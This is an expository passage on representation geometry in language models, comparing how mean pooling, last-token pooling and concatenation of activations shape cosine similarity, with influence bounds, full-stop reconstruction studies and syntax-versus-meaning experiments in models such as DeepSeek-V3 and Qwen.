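$$\frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert h_t - \bar{h} \rVert^2}{\lVert \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. In the worked example this ratio is about 5.9. In GTE-base, a version of BERT with further training for comparing texts, it is close to zero at the final layer. Most tokens there lie near the mean, so comparing single tokens would give much the same result as comparing means. The two-part model behaves in the same way when the local part is weak. With $b = 0.5$, the topic has the larger effect under both rules.

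Hara and colleagues also scored pairs of texts from 0 to 1 for how much averaging hides. The score is high when two texts have similar means but their tokens are spread out differently. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the average score was 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base. One pair had unrelated sentences, about a Virginia Woolf novel and the birthplace of a man named Ghiz, and it scored 0.618 with BERT and 0.024 with GTE-base. Seven of the eight encoders that had further training scored lower than the models they started from. Mean pooling can therefore hide much more in one model than in another with the same architecture.

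The two-part model assumes that each text has a single topic throughout. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that pooling passages with different meanings produces a diluted compromise between them. In the model, if half of a text's tokens are about topic A and half are about topic B, its mean-pooled cosine with a text entirely about A is 0.43, down from 0.69 when both texts are entirely about A. Its last-token cosine with that text is 0.10 if A comes last and 0 if B does.

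The model also omits any component that depends on a token's position, and it gives all token vectors the same length, although those of attention sinks differ in length from the rest.

### Limits on the influence of each input token

The two-part model starts from finished activations and ignores how earlier words shaped them. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, derived limits on that influence for decoders. They consider a very small change to $x_i$, the starting vector of input token $i$, and bound how far the pooled vector can move per unit of change. With positions counted from 0, the bounds for the last token and the mean are

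$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_{T-1}}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \le K\,A_{T-1,i} \qquad\qquad \left\lVert \frac{\partial \bar{y}}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \le \frac{K}{T}\sum_{j=i}^{T-1} A_{j,i}$$

Here $y_j$ is the final activation of token $j$, after the last rescaling, and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of these activations. The constant $K$ is the same for every token and typically grows quickly with the number of layers. The table $A$ describes how information can flow from each input token to each output token. To build it, Ding and colleagues take each layer's attention weights, adjust them for that layer's normalization, and add 1 for each token's own residual stream. They rescale each row to sum to 1, then multiply all the layers' tables together. The causal mask makes $A_{j,i}$ zero whenever token $i$ comes after token $j$.

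A three-token example shows how the two bounds differ. Suppose that at each layer half of a token's weight stays with its own residual stream and the other half is spread equally over itself and all earlier tokens. The bounds, as multiples of $K$, are then:

| Input token | Last token, one layer | Mean, one layer | Last token, two layers | Mean, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
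| Second | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

The final word has the highest limit with last-token pooling, while the first word has the highest with mean pooling. Each column sums to 1 because every row of $A$ does, as with any attention weights. The total limit is therefore the same, but mean pooling gives more of it to early tokens and less to the final one.

Ding and colleagues go further and conclude that mean pooling provably reduces the loss of information from early tokens. They argue that the single entry $A_{T-1,i}$ can shrink rapidly as layers are added, while the sum over a whole column is not guaranteed to decay in the same way. But in the limiting case they cite, every row of $A$ puts all its weight on the first token. The column sums for all later tokens then also shrink to zero, so mean pooling does not preserve their information.

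These are upper bounds, so a token's real influence can be far below its limit, and a higher limit under one rule does not prove a larger influence. The derivation treats attention weights as constants, although changing a word changes where the model attends. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) makes the same simplification in bounds that follow paths across several attention heads. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026), which covers any two tokens at any two layers, also makes it but acknowledges that real attention weights depend on the activations.

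Ding and colleagues also found that mean pooling outperformed last-token pooling in document search in all 21 combinations of three decoders and seven data sets. With Mistral-7B on a data set of arguments, for example, mean pooling scored 45.7 out of 100 and last-token pooling scored 10.7. This result is consistent with their account but does not test the bounds, since last-token pooling could also do badly because the last token's activation has to be used to predict the next token.

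In 2025, Ennadir and colleagues derived different bounds, for a small change to the whole input of a one-layer transformer without a causal mask. Apart from factors common to all the pooling rules, the limit on how far the pooled vector can move is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the mean, 1 for the last token and $\sqrt{T}$ for the sum. For 20 tokens, these are about 0.22, 1 and 4.5. When they added random noise to inputs, the sum was highly sensitive and the mean stayed stable, as the bounds suggest. However, these bounds limit only the distance a vector moves, and cosine similarity depends on that distance relative to the vector's length. The sum and the mean always give the same cosine, even though their limits here differ by a factor of 20.

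## Which features stand out when only the last token is compared?

The last token of a decoder can attend to the whole text, and the model predicts the next token from that token's activation alone. Any feature of the text that affects the prediction must therefore have reached this position by the final layer. This is a good reason to use the last token, but it applies only to features that affect the next token. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that a decoder is not trained to summarize a sentence in its last token's activation.

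The last token's activation also starts out as that token's embedding. It then takes in information from earlier tokens and becomes the basis for a prediction, so the features that drive last-token similarity change with depth. *TokDrift* (2025) tracked this change in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by altering the naming style or spacing in code, which splits it into different tokens. It compared the activations at the last token of each altered stretch before and after the edit. Their cosine similarity was almost 0 at the input layer, where the two vectors are embeddings of different tokens. It rose in the middle layers, then fell again at the last layer.

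### Early layers: the final token itself

Before the first layer, two texts that end in the same token have identical last-token activations, unless the model adds a position vector to its embeddings. The cosine similarity of those activations is 1 even if one text is a recipe and the other a contract. The rest of the text can affect the last-token activation only in the layers that follow.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined how soon that happens in six models with roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the last token's activation after every layer. If a text has activation $x$ at some layer and $y$ at the final layer, and $y_j$ is the final-layer activation of another text $j$, they calculate

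$$A = \frac{\text{number of other texts with } \cos(x, y_j) > \cos(x, y)}{\text{number of other texts}}$$

They call this the competitor fraction. It is 0 if the activation already points more closely towards its own final state than towards any other text's. It averages about 0.5 if the activation contains no information about which final state is its own.

To isolate the effect of the final token, Mudarisov and colleagues collected 2,000 texts, 40 for each of 50 frequent final tokens. They compared each text with the 39 others that shared its final token, and separately with 39 texts that ended differently. After the first layer, the competitor fractions were:

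| Model | Same final token | Different final token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.364 | 0.058 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.253 | 0.059 |

In the Qwen model, about 14 of the 39 texts with the same final token (a fraction of 0.364) were closer to a text's first-layer activation than the text's own final state was, compared with about 2 of the 39 texts with different final tokens. If the first-layer activation held only the token's identity, it would be the same for all 40 texts, and the fraction for the same-token group would average 0.5. The actual fraction is lower, so the earlier text already has some influence after one layer. Texts with the same final token are still much harder to tell apart than texts with different ones.

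This is indirect evidence about similarity, because the measure compares an early activation with final activations, not with other early activations. Texts that end in "of" probably have similar final activations, since similar words tend to follow "of". That alone could increase the number of close competitors.

In a second control, the researchers removed the final token's embedding direction. If $e$ is the embedding scaled to length 1, the new activation is

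$$x' = x - (x \cdot e)\,e$$

and they changed $y$ in the same way. At the first layer of all six models, a text's own final state was still closer than the average alternative. The advantage in cosine ranged from 0.016 in Gemma-2B to 0.112 in Gemma-7B. With Euclidean distance, the advantage disappeared from the early layers of three models and did not return until layer 13 in Qwen2.5-7B. Even the cosine result does not prove that context is responsible. By the end of the first layer, the network may have written information about the token in other directions, which this subtraction leaves in place. Matching the final tokens is therefore the more convincing control.

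To test whether shared documents influenced the results, Mudarisov and colleagues also excluded alternatives from the same document as the text. The results hardly changed, but only about 6 of each text's 1,023 alternatives came from its own document, so this test provides little evidence about the influence of topic.

Competitor fractions generally fall with depth, but the set of competitors also changes. Some final states that were farther from the activation than the text's own final state at one layer became closer at the next. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that this could not happen if the activation moved in a straight line towards its final state. Whether alternative $j$ is closer by cosine depends on the sign of $x \cdot (u - u_j)$, where $u$ and $u_j$ are the directions of the two final states. This quantity changes linearly along a straight path and cannot be negative at the end,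 so an alternative that is farther away at one point cannot become closer later. The texts that seem closest at one layer therefore do not necessarily approximate the set that will seem closest later.

### Late layers: the coming prediction

At the final layer, the model rescales the last token's activation $y$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary token. A softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

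$$p = \text{softmax}(W\,N(y))$$

The rescaling $N$ removes differences in the activations' length, so two texts whose final activations point in the same direction receive the same prediction. Texts that receive the same prediction need not have final activations that point in the same direction, but training favors placing texts with similar continuations near each other.

Mudarisov and colleagues found that, in all six models, final states with the same most probable next token were closer together on average than those with different ones. They also compared the cosine distance between two final states with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The correlation ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a linear relationship accounts for only 6% to 40% of the variation (the squared correlation).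 They did not hold the final input token fixed, so some states that share a prediction may be close because their texts end in the same word. The group has not released the code or activations needed to check the figures.

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small decoders on three artificial languages to study how grouping by prediction develops during training. In the simplest language, each input consists of an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of circle, square, triangle or star. The network must output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Each label is a separate output, so the correct answers don't indicate that "red circle" is more like "red star" than like "blue star".

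A theory called neural collapse predicts what happens when a network trains on such data until its error disappears. All inputs with the same label end up with the same activation, and all the labels end up equally far apart. For eight labels, this means a cosine of -1/7 between any two:

| Pair of inputs | Attributes in common | Cosine after full collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Two red circles | 2 | 1 |
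| A red circle and a red star | 1 | -0.14 |
| A red circle and a blue star | 0 | -0.14 |

Zhao and colleagues used RSA to test whether the last-layer activations followed the second column or the third. Early in training, the activations followed the number of shared attributes, with a correlation close to 1 for some networks. Later, this correlation fell and the activations matched the labels more closely. The largest networks showed both stages most clearly. Inputs with the same label also share both attributes, so grouping by label could produce some of the early correlation. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels, and found the same rise and fall.

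At full collapse, a shared color has no effect on similarity unless the shape is also the same. Someone who compared only the final activations of red circles, red stars and blue stars would therefore conclude that color does not matter, although the network must use it to produce half of every label.

The attributes may appear first because inputs with a shared attribute use some of the same weights. In a simplified model without attention, a training step that improves the answer for one red input therefore also moves the other red inputs in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the starting weights, the first step changes the activations partly in proportion to the number of attributes the inputs share. Further training then separates the labels.

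The other two languages are more like real ones. In the second, the classes of the subject and verb determine the class of the object. In the third, a tree structure determines which earlier word sets the category of the answer. Grouping by meaning again appeared early and then weakened, but less completely than in the first language. In the third language, the narrowest networks kept much of it.

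Language models are unlikely to collapse as far as these networks did. Zhao and colleagues trained each network for 10,000 passes over the same data, with one prediction per input. A language model is trained on most of its texts only a few times and makes a prediction at every position, where several next words are often plausible. The effect should still go in the same direction, because the last activation has to support a prediction in both cases.

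Grouping by label was generally strongest in layers near the output, while in the first language, grouping by attribute could persist in earlier and middle layers. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* cites a consistent result, that intermediate layers often did better than the final one across 32 tasks that use activations to represent texts.

### Style in the middle and deep layers

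The last token's activation can also reflect properties spread over the whole text. Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, tested this with novels. They cut each book into excerpts of equal length, typically 8 to 128 tokens. An excerpt could stop at a comma, an article or the middle of a word, so the excerpts from one book had many different final tokens and likely continuations. They then trained classifiers to identify the book from the last token's activation alone.

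The main model was Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. A linear classifier could distinguish George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with over 90% accuracy when given longer excerpts and deeper layers, but it did little better than the 50% expected by chance with very short excerpts or shallow layers. Three other models with 1 to 2 billion parameters showed the same pattern. This is consistent with early-layer activations mainly reflecting the final token.

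A nonlinear classifier identified which of 13 books an excerpt came from with 75% accuracy, using 128 tokens and the last layer. Its mistakes were much more common between books by the same author:

| Author | Confusion with the author's other books | Confusion with other authors' books |
|---|---|---|
| Herman Melville | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Jane Austen | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Mark Twain | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Nathaniel Hawthorne | 45.6% | 3.3% |
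| Virginia Woolf | 44.8% | 2.1% |

Sarfati and colleagues interpret this as evidence of style. But an author's books can also resemble one another in setting and subject, as Austen's three novels of English courtship do. To control for topic, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write about the same six themes in a nineteenth-century style. A linear classifier could still tell the two models' texts apart. This makes topic a less likely explanation, although two generated novels on the same theme can have different characters and settings.

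The signal depends little on word order. When the researchers shuffled every token in the Eliot and Woolf excerpts, a classifier trained on the shuffled text was still 97% accurate. Shuffling blocks of 32 tokens gave 92%. Vocabulary, including characters' names, is therefore enough to separate the books. Names could also help explain why a classifier trained to distinguish Flaubert from Hugo in French was 79% accurate on the French text and 82% accurate on English translations of the same novels.

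A probe's accuracy alone does not show that authorship drives similarity. Accuracy peaked when the researchers kept only the 16 or so directions along which the activations varied most. This suggests that authorship has some effect, because directions with large variance usually have a large influence on cosine similarity. However, the average activations of different books were close together. A map of the cosine distances between 12 English-language novels spans only about 0.2 along its longer axis.

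Each excerpt's final token and likely continuation may add variation unrelated to its author, which would explain why authorship is easy to classify but has only a small effect on cosine similarity. In informal tests on sentences that share syntax or meaning, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) also found a weaker signal with last tokens than with averages or concatenations, though the patterns were similar.

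### When texts end in the same token

In many collections, texts end in predictable ways. Statements end in full stops, questions in question marks and programs in closing brackets. If the ending correlates with the feature under study, last-token similarity can give a badly wrong estimate of that feature's effect.

The two-part model from the previous section shows how large the error can be. With the strengths used there and the final token as the local part, the last-token cosines are:

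| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same final token | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Different final tokens | 0.1 | 0 |

Sharing a topic raises the cosine by 0.1 whether or not the endings match. But if all the texts about cooking are instructions ending in full stops and all the texts about travel are questions, pairs on the same topic score 1.0 and pairs on different topics score 0, so topic seems to have ten times its real effect. A permutation test would not reveal this mistake, because the two groups of pairs do differ, and the mistake is in attributing the whole difference to topic.

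Giving every text the same ending solves this problem but makes even unrelated texts look very similar. In the example, all pairs now score at least 0.9. Subtracting the mean activation removes the part that comes from the shared token and leaves the differences between topics. The endings must match exactly, since a trailing space or line break can change the final token.

Prompts to chat models often share an ending because the software wraps each one in a template, which typically finishes with the markers that open the assistant's turn. If a researcher takes the last activation after applying the template, it belongs to the same marker for every prompt, so differences can come only from the earlier text, as with the shared suffix in Christensen and colleagues' experiments on code. At late layers, however, the model uses that activation to predict the first word of its reply. Two unrelated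 requests could look similar there because the model is about to begin both answers with "Sure".

### What full stops store

Several studies suggest that a full stop, despite having little meaning of its own, often holds a great deal of information about the text before it. *SepLLM* (2024) observed that commas, full stops and other separators receive more attention than nouns and verbs, and proposed that they compress the segment they close.

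In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested how much information about the preceding text each token's activations contain. They combined a token's activations from all layers and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the earlier text from them. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners, such as "the", and worst from nouns and adjectives. Comparing last tokens may therefore capture more of the context when a text ends in a full stop than when it is cut off at a noun, even with the same model and layer.

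Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation from test questions. The accuracy of four models fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, which hides facts in long texts. Deleting punctuation may remove a place where the models store information, but it also makes the text harder to parse and unlike most of what they saw in training.

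*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives more direct evidence from the activations of full stops in seven language models at five depths. For each model and depth, a small transformer learned to reconstruct the preceding sentence or list from the full stop's activation alone. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right and in the right place.

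| Text before the full stop | Example | Exact reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | "The spy helped the poet" | 100% |
| List of three to five nouns | "lion, trouble, kindness" | typically above 85% |
| Sentence with varied syntax | "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer" | typically above 50% |

The simple sentences used only 80 nouns and 16 verbs, and the other sentences also came from small vocabularies, so they were much easier to reconstruct than ordinary text. Still, the activation had to differ between "The captain helped the baker" and "The baker helped the captain".

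The study then tested how the full stop stores this information by using vectors for the words and vectors for their roles to approximate each activation. Defining a role by a word's distance from the start and end of the sentence worked much better than defining it by grammatical function. If this structure also accounts for most of the variation between activations, two sentences will look more similar at the full stop when they have the same words in the same places than when they share only their grammar. The study judged the approximations by whether they reproduced the sentence, so it doesn't show how much of the cosine similarity they explain.

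For the simple sentences, reconstruction was perfect even after the first layer. At that depth, the activation presumably still mostly represents the full stop itself, so unrelated sentences should have very similar activations. A trained network can still recover every word from the small differences between them. Like Houghton and colleagues, the researchers first rescaled each dimension, which ordinary cosine similarity does not do.

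In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the information stored at punctuation tokens. They fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then zeroed some activations, one layer at a time. Punctuation is necessary at a layer if zeroing the activations at full stops and question marks makes the answers wrong, and sufficient if the answers stay correct when all other activations are zeroed.

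| Model | Layers where punctuation is both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | None |

Even the GPT-2 result is partly ambiguous. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was enough to preserve high accuracy. But in prompts like the example, the question mark is also the final token, from which a decoder produces its answer, so its importance may come from its position.

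A second experiment avoids this problem by replacing the activation of the first full stop with one from another prompt. If the full stop holds a summary that the model uses, the model should answer as if its prompt had begun with the other prompt's first sentence. DeepSeek did so in around 60% of cases when the replacement was made at layer 4, compared with about 20% at earlier layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it was almost absent in Gemma. Since another Gemma model was among the seven whose full stops allowed reconstruction, a full stop may hold information about a sentence that the model doesn't use from that position.

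Researchers can also put each sentence into a template that ends with a prompt for its meaning in one word, then compare the activations at the last token. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* describes this method, called PromptEOL, which gives usable sentence representations without further training. Every text now ends with the same token, and the model predicts a word for the sentence's meaning instead of its continuation. Two sentences with the same gist should therefore become more similar, while differences in syntax or style that do not affect the one-word answer may become harder to detect.

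## What does averaging over tokens bring out, and what does it erase?

On the whole, real language models behave as the two-part model predicts. Averaging makes it easier to find texts with the same meaning but harder to find texts with the same syntax. The most direct evidence comes from two studies of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter decoder, by overlapping groups of researchers. A third study, by a different group, found that averaging helped a lot when done over text the model generated, but not when done over the prompt.

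### Sentences and their translations

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to identify the most semantically informative deep representations*, a version of the translation study described earlier, compared different ways of representing a sentence. The sentences, again from novels, were mostly 40 to 50 tokens long, and DeepSeek-V3 read each language separately and without any instruction. For each sentence, the researchers took the last token's activation, the average of the last 20 activations, or the same 20 joined end to end, which gives a vector of 143,360 numbers. The neighbours of the sentences and those of their translations overlapped to these extents:

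| Rule | Highest neighbour overlap at any layer |
|---|---|
| Last token | about 0.1 |
| Concatenation of 20 tokens | about 0.2 |
| Average of 20 tokens | about 0.4 |

Information Imbalance was also lower with averaging than with concatenation at every layer. With concatenation, the imbalance from English to Spanish fell to about 0.2 between 40% and 90% of the way through the network. Averages also predicted translations best in these layers, but their advantage over concatenation was largest in the first and last layers. Acevedo and colleagues attribute this to positional information, which averaging removes and which matters most where the model processes the input or prepares the output.

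Word order can affect the measures even though they never compare an English activation directly with a Spanish one. With concatenation, two English sentences become neighbours partly because they have similar words at the same distance from the end. Translation moves words around, so the Spanish versions may no longer match at those positions. With averages, the positions of the similar words make no difference.

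A sentence often shares characters' names, numbers and internal punctuation with its translation, as well as meaning. These surface features could also make the same sentences neighbours in both languages. The shuffled pairs described earlier do not rule this out, because shuffling removes the matches in surface features along with the matches in meaning.

The choice of pooling also affected whether CKA agreed with neighbour overlap and Information Imbalance. For last tokens and averages, all three measures showed roughly the same pattern across layers. For concatenated tokens, CKA was very high in the early layers, where the other two measures showed little similarity. Acevedo and colleagues suspect that the high CKA is an artefact of the very large number of dimensions.

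Acevedo and colleagues also varied the number of concatenated tokens, counting back from the end. In the shorter sentences, prediction improved up to about 20 tokens and then got worse, probably because a decoder's earliest tokens have access to so little of the sentence. In sentences of 100 to 200 tokens, Information Imbalance kept falling until about 50 tokens, where it reached roughly 0.05. They conclude that anyone averaging tokens should use the last 10 to 20. That is a sensible guess, but it comes from experiments with concatenation, and uninformative early tokens might affect averaging more or less.

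### The missing full stops

A weakness of the last-token result is that two sentences could be neighbours in both languages simply because both end in a quotation mark, since a line of dialogue usually remains dialogue in translation. Acevedo and colleagues left out the final two tokens of every sentence because these were consistently punctuation and would have introduced trivial similarities.

But without the punctuation, the "last token" is the final word or a piece of it. As the previous section described, Razzhigaev and colleagues could reconstruct earlier text much better from punctuation than from nouns. The final words of a sentence and its translation may also have different meanings. An English sentence that ends in "the white house" ends in "la casa blanca" in Spanish, so the last token belongs to "house" in English and to "white" in Spanish. The average and the concatenation lose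 the same two tokens but still have 20 others.

The comparison therefore shows that the last word is a poor summary of a sentence, and it probably makes last-token pooling look worse than it is, though how much worse is unclear. A fairer test would keep only sentences that end in an identical full stop, then compare the activation of that full stop with the average. The second study of DeepSeek-V3 found a weaker signal with last tokens in informal tests, but it does not resolve the question because its example sentences have no final punctuation.

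Punctuation is probably not the only reason that neighbour overlap with last tokens was just 0.031 at the final layer. Activations there have to support predicting the next token, so sentences with different meanings can have similar activations, as *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) also argues. Concatenation did little better at this layer, with an overlap of 0.035.

### Syntax against meaning

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* used similar methods to compare two features in DeepSeek-V3. The researchers had chatbots write about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words, following 96 templates. Each template is a fixed sequence of parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun, verb, preposition, article, noun. Every sentence had two kinds of partner:

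- A syntax twin follows the same template but has an unrelated meaning. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" goes with "A clever fox hid behind a bush".
- A paraphrase has the same meaning but a different structure. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" goes with "The rules must be followed with care".

Twins had only about 10% of their words in common, so shared vocabulary cannot explain much of their similarity. To score a set of pairs, the researchers averaged the Information Imbalance in the two directions and subtracted the result from 1. The score is 0 if the neighbours of the original sentences carry no information about the neighbours of their partners, and 1 if the nearest neighbours are the same. Randomly matched sentences scored about 0 at every layer.

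| Pairs | Concatenated tokens | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same syntax | Above 0.7 at every layer | Lower throughout, but above 0.4 |
| Same meaning | Low in early layers, high in central layers | Same pattern, with higher scores |

With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 means that a sentence's nearest neighbour in one representation ranks about 300th on average in the other, and a score of 0.4 means that it ranks about 600th. Averaging therefore makes syntax a much weaker guide to which sentences are neighbours, though still far better than chance.

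The researchers pooled the last six tokens for the syntax pairs and the last three for the meaning pairs, in each case the length of the shortest sentence in the data set. This difference does not seem to matter for concatenation, because repeating the syntax comparison with three tokens gave an almost identical curve.

Adding a syntactic part to the two-part model shows how this reversal can happen. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a direction for the sentence's meaning with strength 1, one for the individual word with strength 1, and one for the word's part of speech with strength 2. If a sentence has six tokens, all different parts of speech, the cosines are:

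| What two sentences share | Concatenation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| The same parts of speech in the same order | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| The same parts of speech, all in different positions | 0 | 0.36 |

A sentence's nearest neighbours share its syntax when the activations are concatenated, but share its meaning when the same activations are averaged. The last row suggests that averaging erases the order of the parts of speech more than the parts of speech themselves. This could be why the real syntax score stayed above 0.4, since twins always contain the same number of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Comparing pairs with the same parts of speech in a different order would show how much of the remaining similarity reflects sentence structure.

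The design of the pairs also contributes to the result. Twins match word for word in their parts of speech, which suits concatenation. The researchers asked for paraphrases with different structures, which suits averaging. If they had replaced words with synonyms and kept the order, concatenation might have detected the shared meaning just as well. The result therefore shows only that averages capture meaning that two sentences express in different orders.

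The result for meaning doesn't seem to come from shared words. English paraphrases could share up to 65% of their words with the original, but translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish gave similar curves and slightly higher scores.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* proposes that syntax changes quickly from token to token while meaning changes slowly, which would fit Der and colleagues' description of averaging as a low-pass filter. The researchers have not yet tested this. They also note that their sentences have at most ten words, so the effect of averaging over a paragraph is still unknown.

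### Removing syntax or meaning from the activations

High similarity between twins shows that the activations preserve something the twins share. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* removes syntax or meaning from the activations and measures the similarity again to identify more precisely what that is.

For syntax, the researchers average the activations of many sentences with the same template. Their differences in meaning should mostly cancel out, leaving a vector for what the sentences share, called the syntax centroid. For meaning, they average the activations of a sentence's six translations. They then remove the centroid's direction from the sentence's pooled activation, as Mudarisov and colleagues did with the direction of the final token's embedding.

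Subtracting the whole centroid instead would be a mistake. In early layers, an English sentence has almost nothing in common with its translations, so subtracting the translations' average from the sentence and its paraphrase would add the same new component to both. Subtracting the average of the Spanish translations made unrelated-looking activations similar.

The centroid subtracted from an original sentence comes from the twins, and the centroid subtracted from a twin comes from the originals. Otherwise, the subtraction could weaken a sentence's links to its neighbours simply because they were part of the centroid.

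Removing the syntax centroid eliminated much of the similarity between twins, with both concatenated and averaged tokens. As a control, the researchers removed the centroid of a different, randomly chosen template, which should reduce similarity less if the effect is specific to the sentence's own syntax. It did reduce similarity less at every layer with averaged tokens, and in the early and late layers with concatenated tokens. But in the middle layers, removing the wrong centroid from concatenated tokens also had a strong effect, which the researchers could not explain, so the evidence that these centroids isolate a particular syntactic structure is weakest there.

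Removing the meaning centroid sharply reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mainly in the central layers, where it had been highest. Removing an unrelated sentence's centroid had a smaller effect.

Removing the syntax centroid clearly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers, but the similarity between syntax twins stayed largely intact when meaning was removed. Removing an unrelated meaning centroid had about the same small effect on the twins. One possible reason for the difference is that syntax helps determine who did what to whom, so the syntax centroid includes some information about meaning.

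Two further tests measured how well the altered activations could identify a sentence's template or its paraphrase. The first was a classifier that had to choose among the 96 templates. The second ranked all the paraphrases by cosine similarity and counted how often the right one was in the top three. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3 at the best layer for each test:

| Removed from the activations | Template identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
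|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| The sentence's meaning centroid | 85% | 66% |
| Another sentence's meaning centroid | 85% | 83% |
| The sentence's syntax centroid | 10% | 90% |
| Another template's syntax centroid | 81% | 85% |

The smaller models Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B showed the same pattern, and removing the syntax centroid reduced their template accuracy to 1%, about chance. The two columns come from different tests, the first on concatenated tokens and the second on averages, so they can't be used to compare pooling rules.

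Removing syntax made the right paraphrase slightly easier to find, although it had lowered the similarity score for paraphrases. These results are compatible because the ranking and the score measure different things. The ranking compares a sentence directly with its paraphrase, whose syntax differs by design, so removing syntax removes a difference between them. The similarity score compares the neighbours of the originals with the neighbours of the paraphrases, and removing syntax can make those neighbours match less well even while each sentence moves closer to its own paraphrase.

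To compare both features in the same activations, the researchers also subtracted the average of all sentences and calculated how much of each activation's squared length lay along its syntax centroid and how much along its meaning centroid. Averaging tokens instead of concatenating them reduced the share for syntax and increased the share for meaning. Since the sentences, model and layers were the same, this is the clearest evidence that pooling changes how much each feature contributes. The two centroids together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length in the central layers, so most of what distinguishes one sentence's activation from another's lies outside both.

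Under either rule, syntax had the larger share in the first layers and meaning in the central ones. In DeepSeek-V3, similarity between paraphrases stayed high until almost the last layer, but in Gemma3-12B it peaked much earlier and then went through a deep dip. Comparing models at a single late layer could therefore suggest that shared meaning matters a great deal in one model and little in another.

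### Averaging over generated text

In both studies, the researchers pooled activations over text that the model had only read. Wang and colleagues also pooled them over text that the model wrote. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia, each preceded by the words "Imagine what it would look like to see:", and let it generate 128 tokens. The model was not given the images. They then tested whether captions with similar activations belonged to images that look alike according to DINOv2, a network trained on images alone.

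Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) found in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* that asking a text-only model to "see" or "hear" brings its activations closer to those of networks for images or sound. A prompt to "see" therefore makes visual features more prominent before anyone chooses a pooling rule.

For the score, the researchers used a corrected version of CKA. Ordinary CKA can be high for unrelated data when the vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of texts. The corrected version leaves out each text's similarity to itself and adjusts the centering, so unrelated data score about 0. At the final layer, the results were:

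| Tokens and rule | Alignment with image activations |
|---|---|
| Generated text, average | 0.41 |
| Generated text, highest value in each dimension | 0.35 |
| Generated text, average weighted by attention | 0.29 |
| Generated text, best single token | 0.29 |
| Prompt, average | 0.18 |

Averaging the generated tokens worked better than using even the best single token, which the researchers could identify only by comparing every position with the images. Combining averages over the first, middle and last thirds of the text also worked better than using any one of them. The same was true when the model solved mathematics and science problems and was compared with written solutions, and when it described proteins and was compared with protein structures.

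The average also did best on three other tests with the same captions. In the table below, "neighbour overlap" is the share of a caption's ten nearest neighbours that are also among its image's ten nearest. With 1,024 captions, chance would give about 0.01. "Median rank" is how far down a caption's list of neighbours the first of those ten images typically appears, so lower is better. "Cluster agreement" compares groups found separately in the two sets of activations.

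| Tokens and rule | Neighbour overlap | Median rank | Cluster agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text, average | 0.121 | 7 | 0.095 |
| Caption, average | 0.078 | 12 | 0.040 |
| Caption, last token | 0.062 | 19 | 0.045 |
| Generated text, last token | 0.029 | 39 | 0.006 |

The last generated token ranked lowest on every test. The model stops after 128 tokens whether or not it has finished, so this token is often arbitrary. In one printed example, it is "Now", the first word of a new paragraph.

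The gap between 0.41 and 0.18 is only partly an effect of pooling, because the generated text also contains information that the caption lacks. Wang and colleagues describe generation as making the caption's content more accessible, but when the caption mentioned the closed Poolbeg generating station, Qwen3-14B also recalled that it is a power station in Dublin and that it was probably gas-fired.

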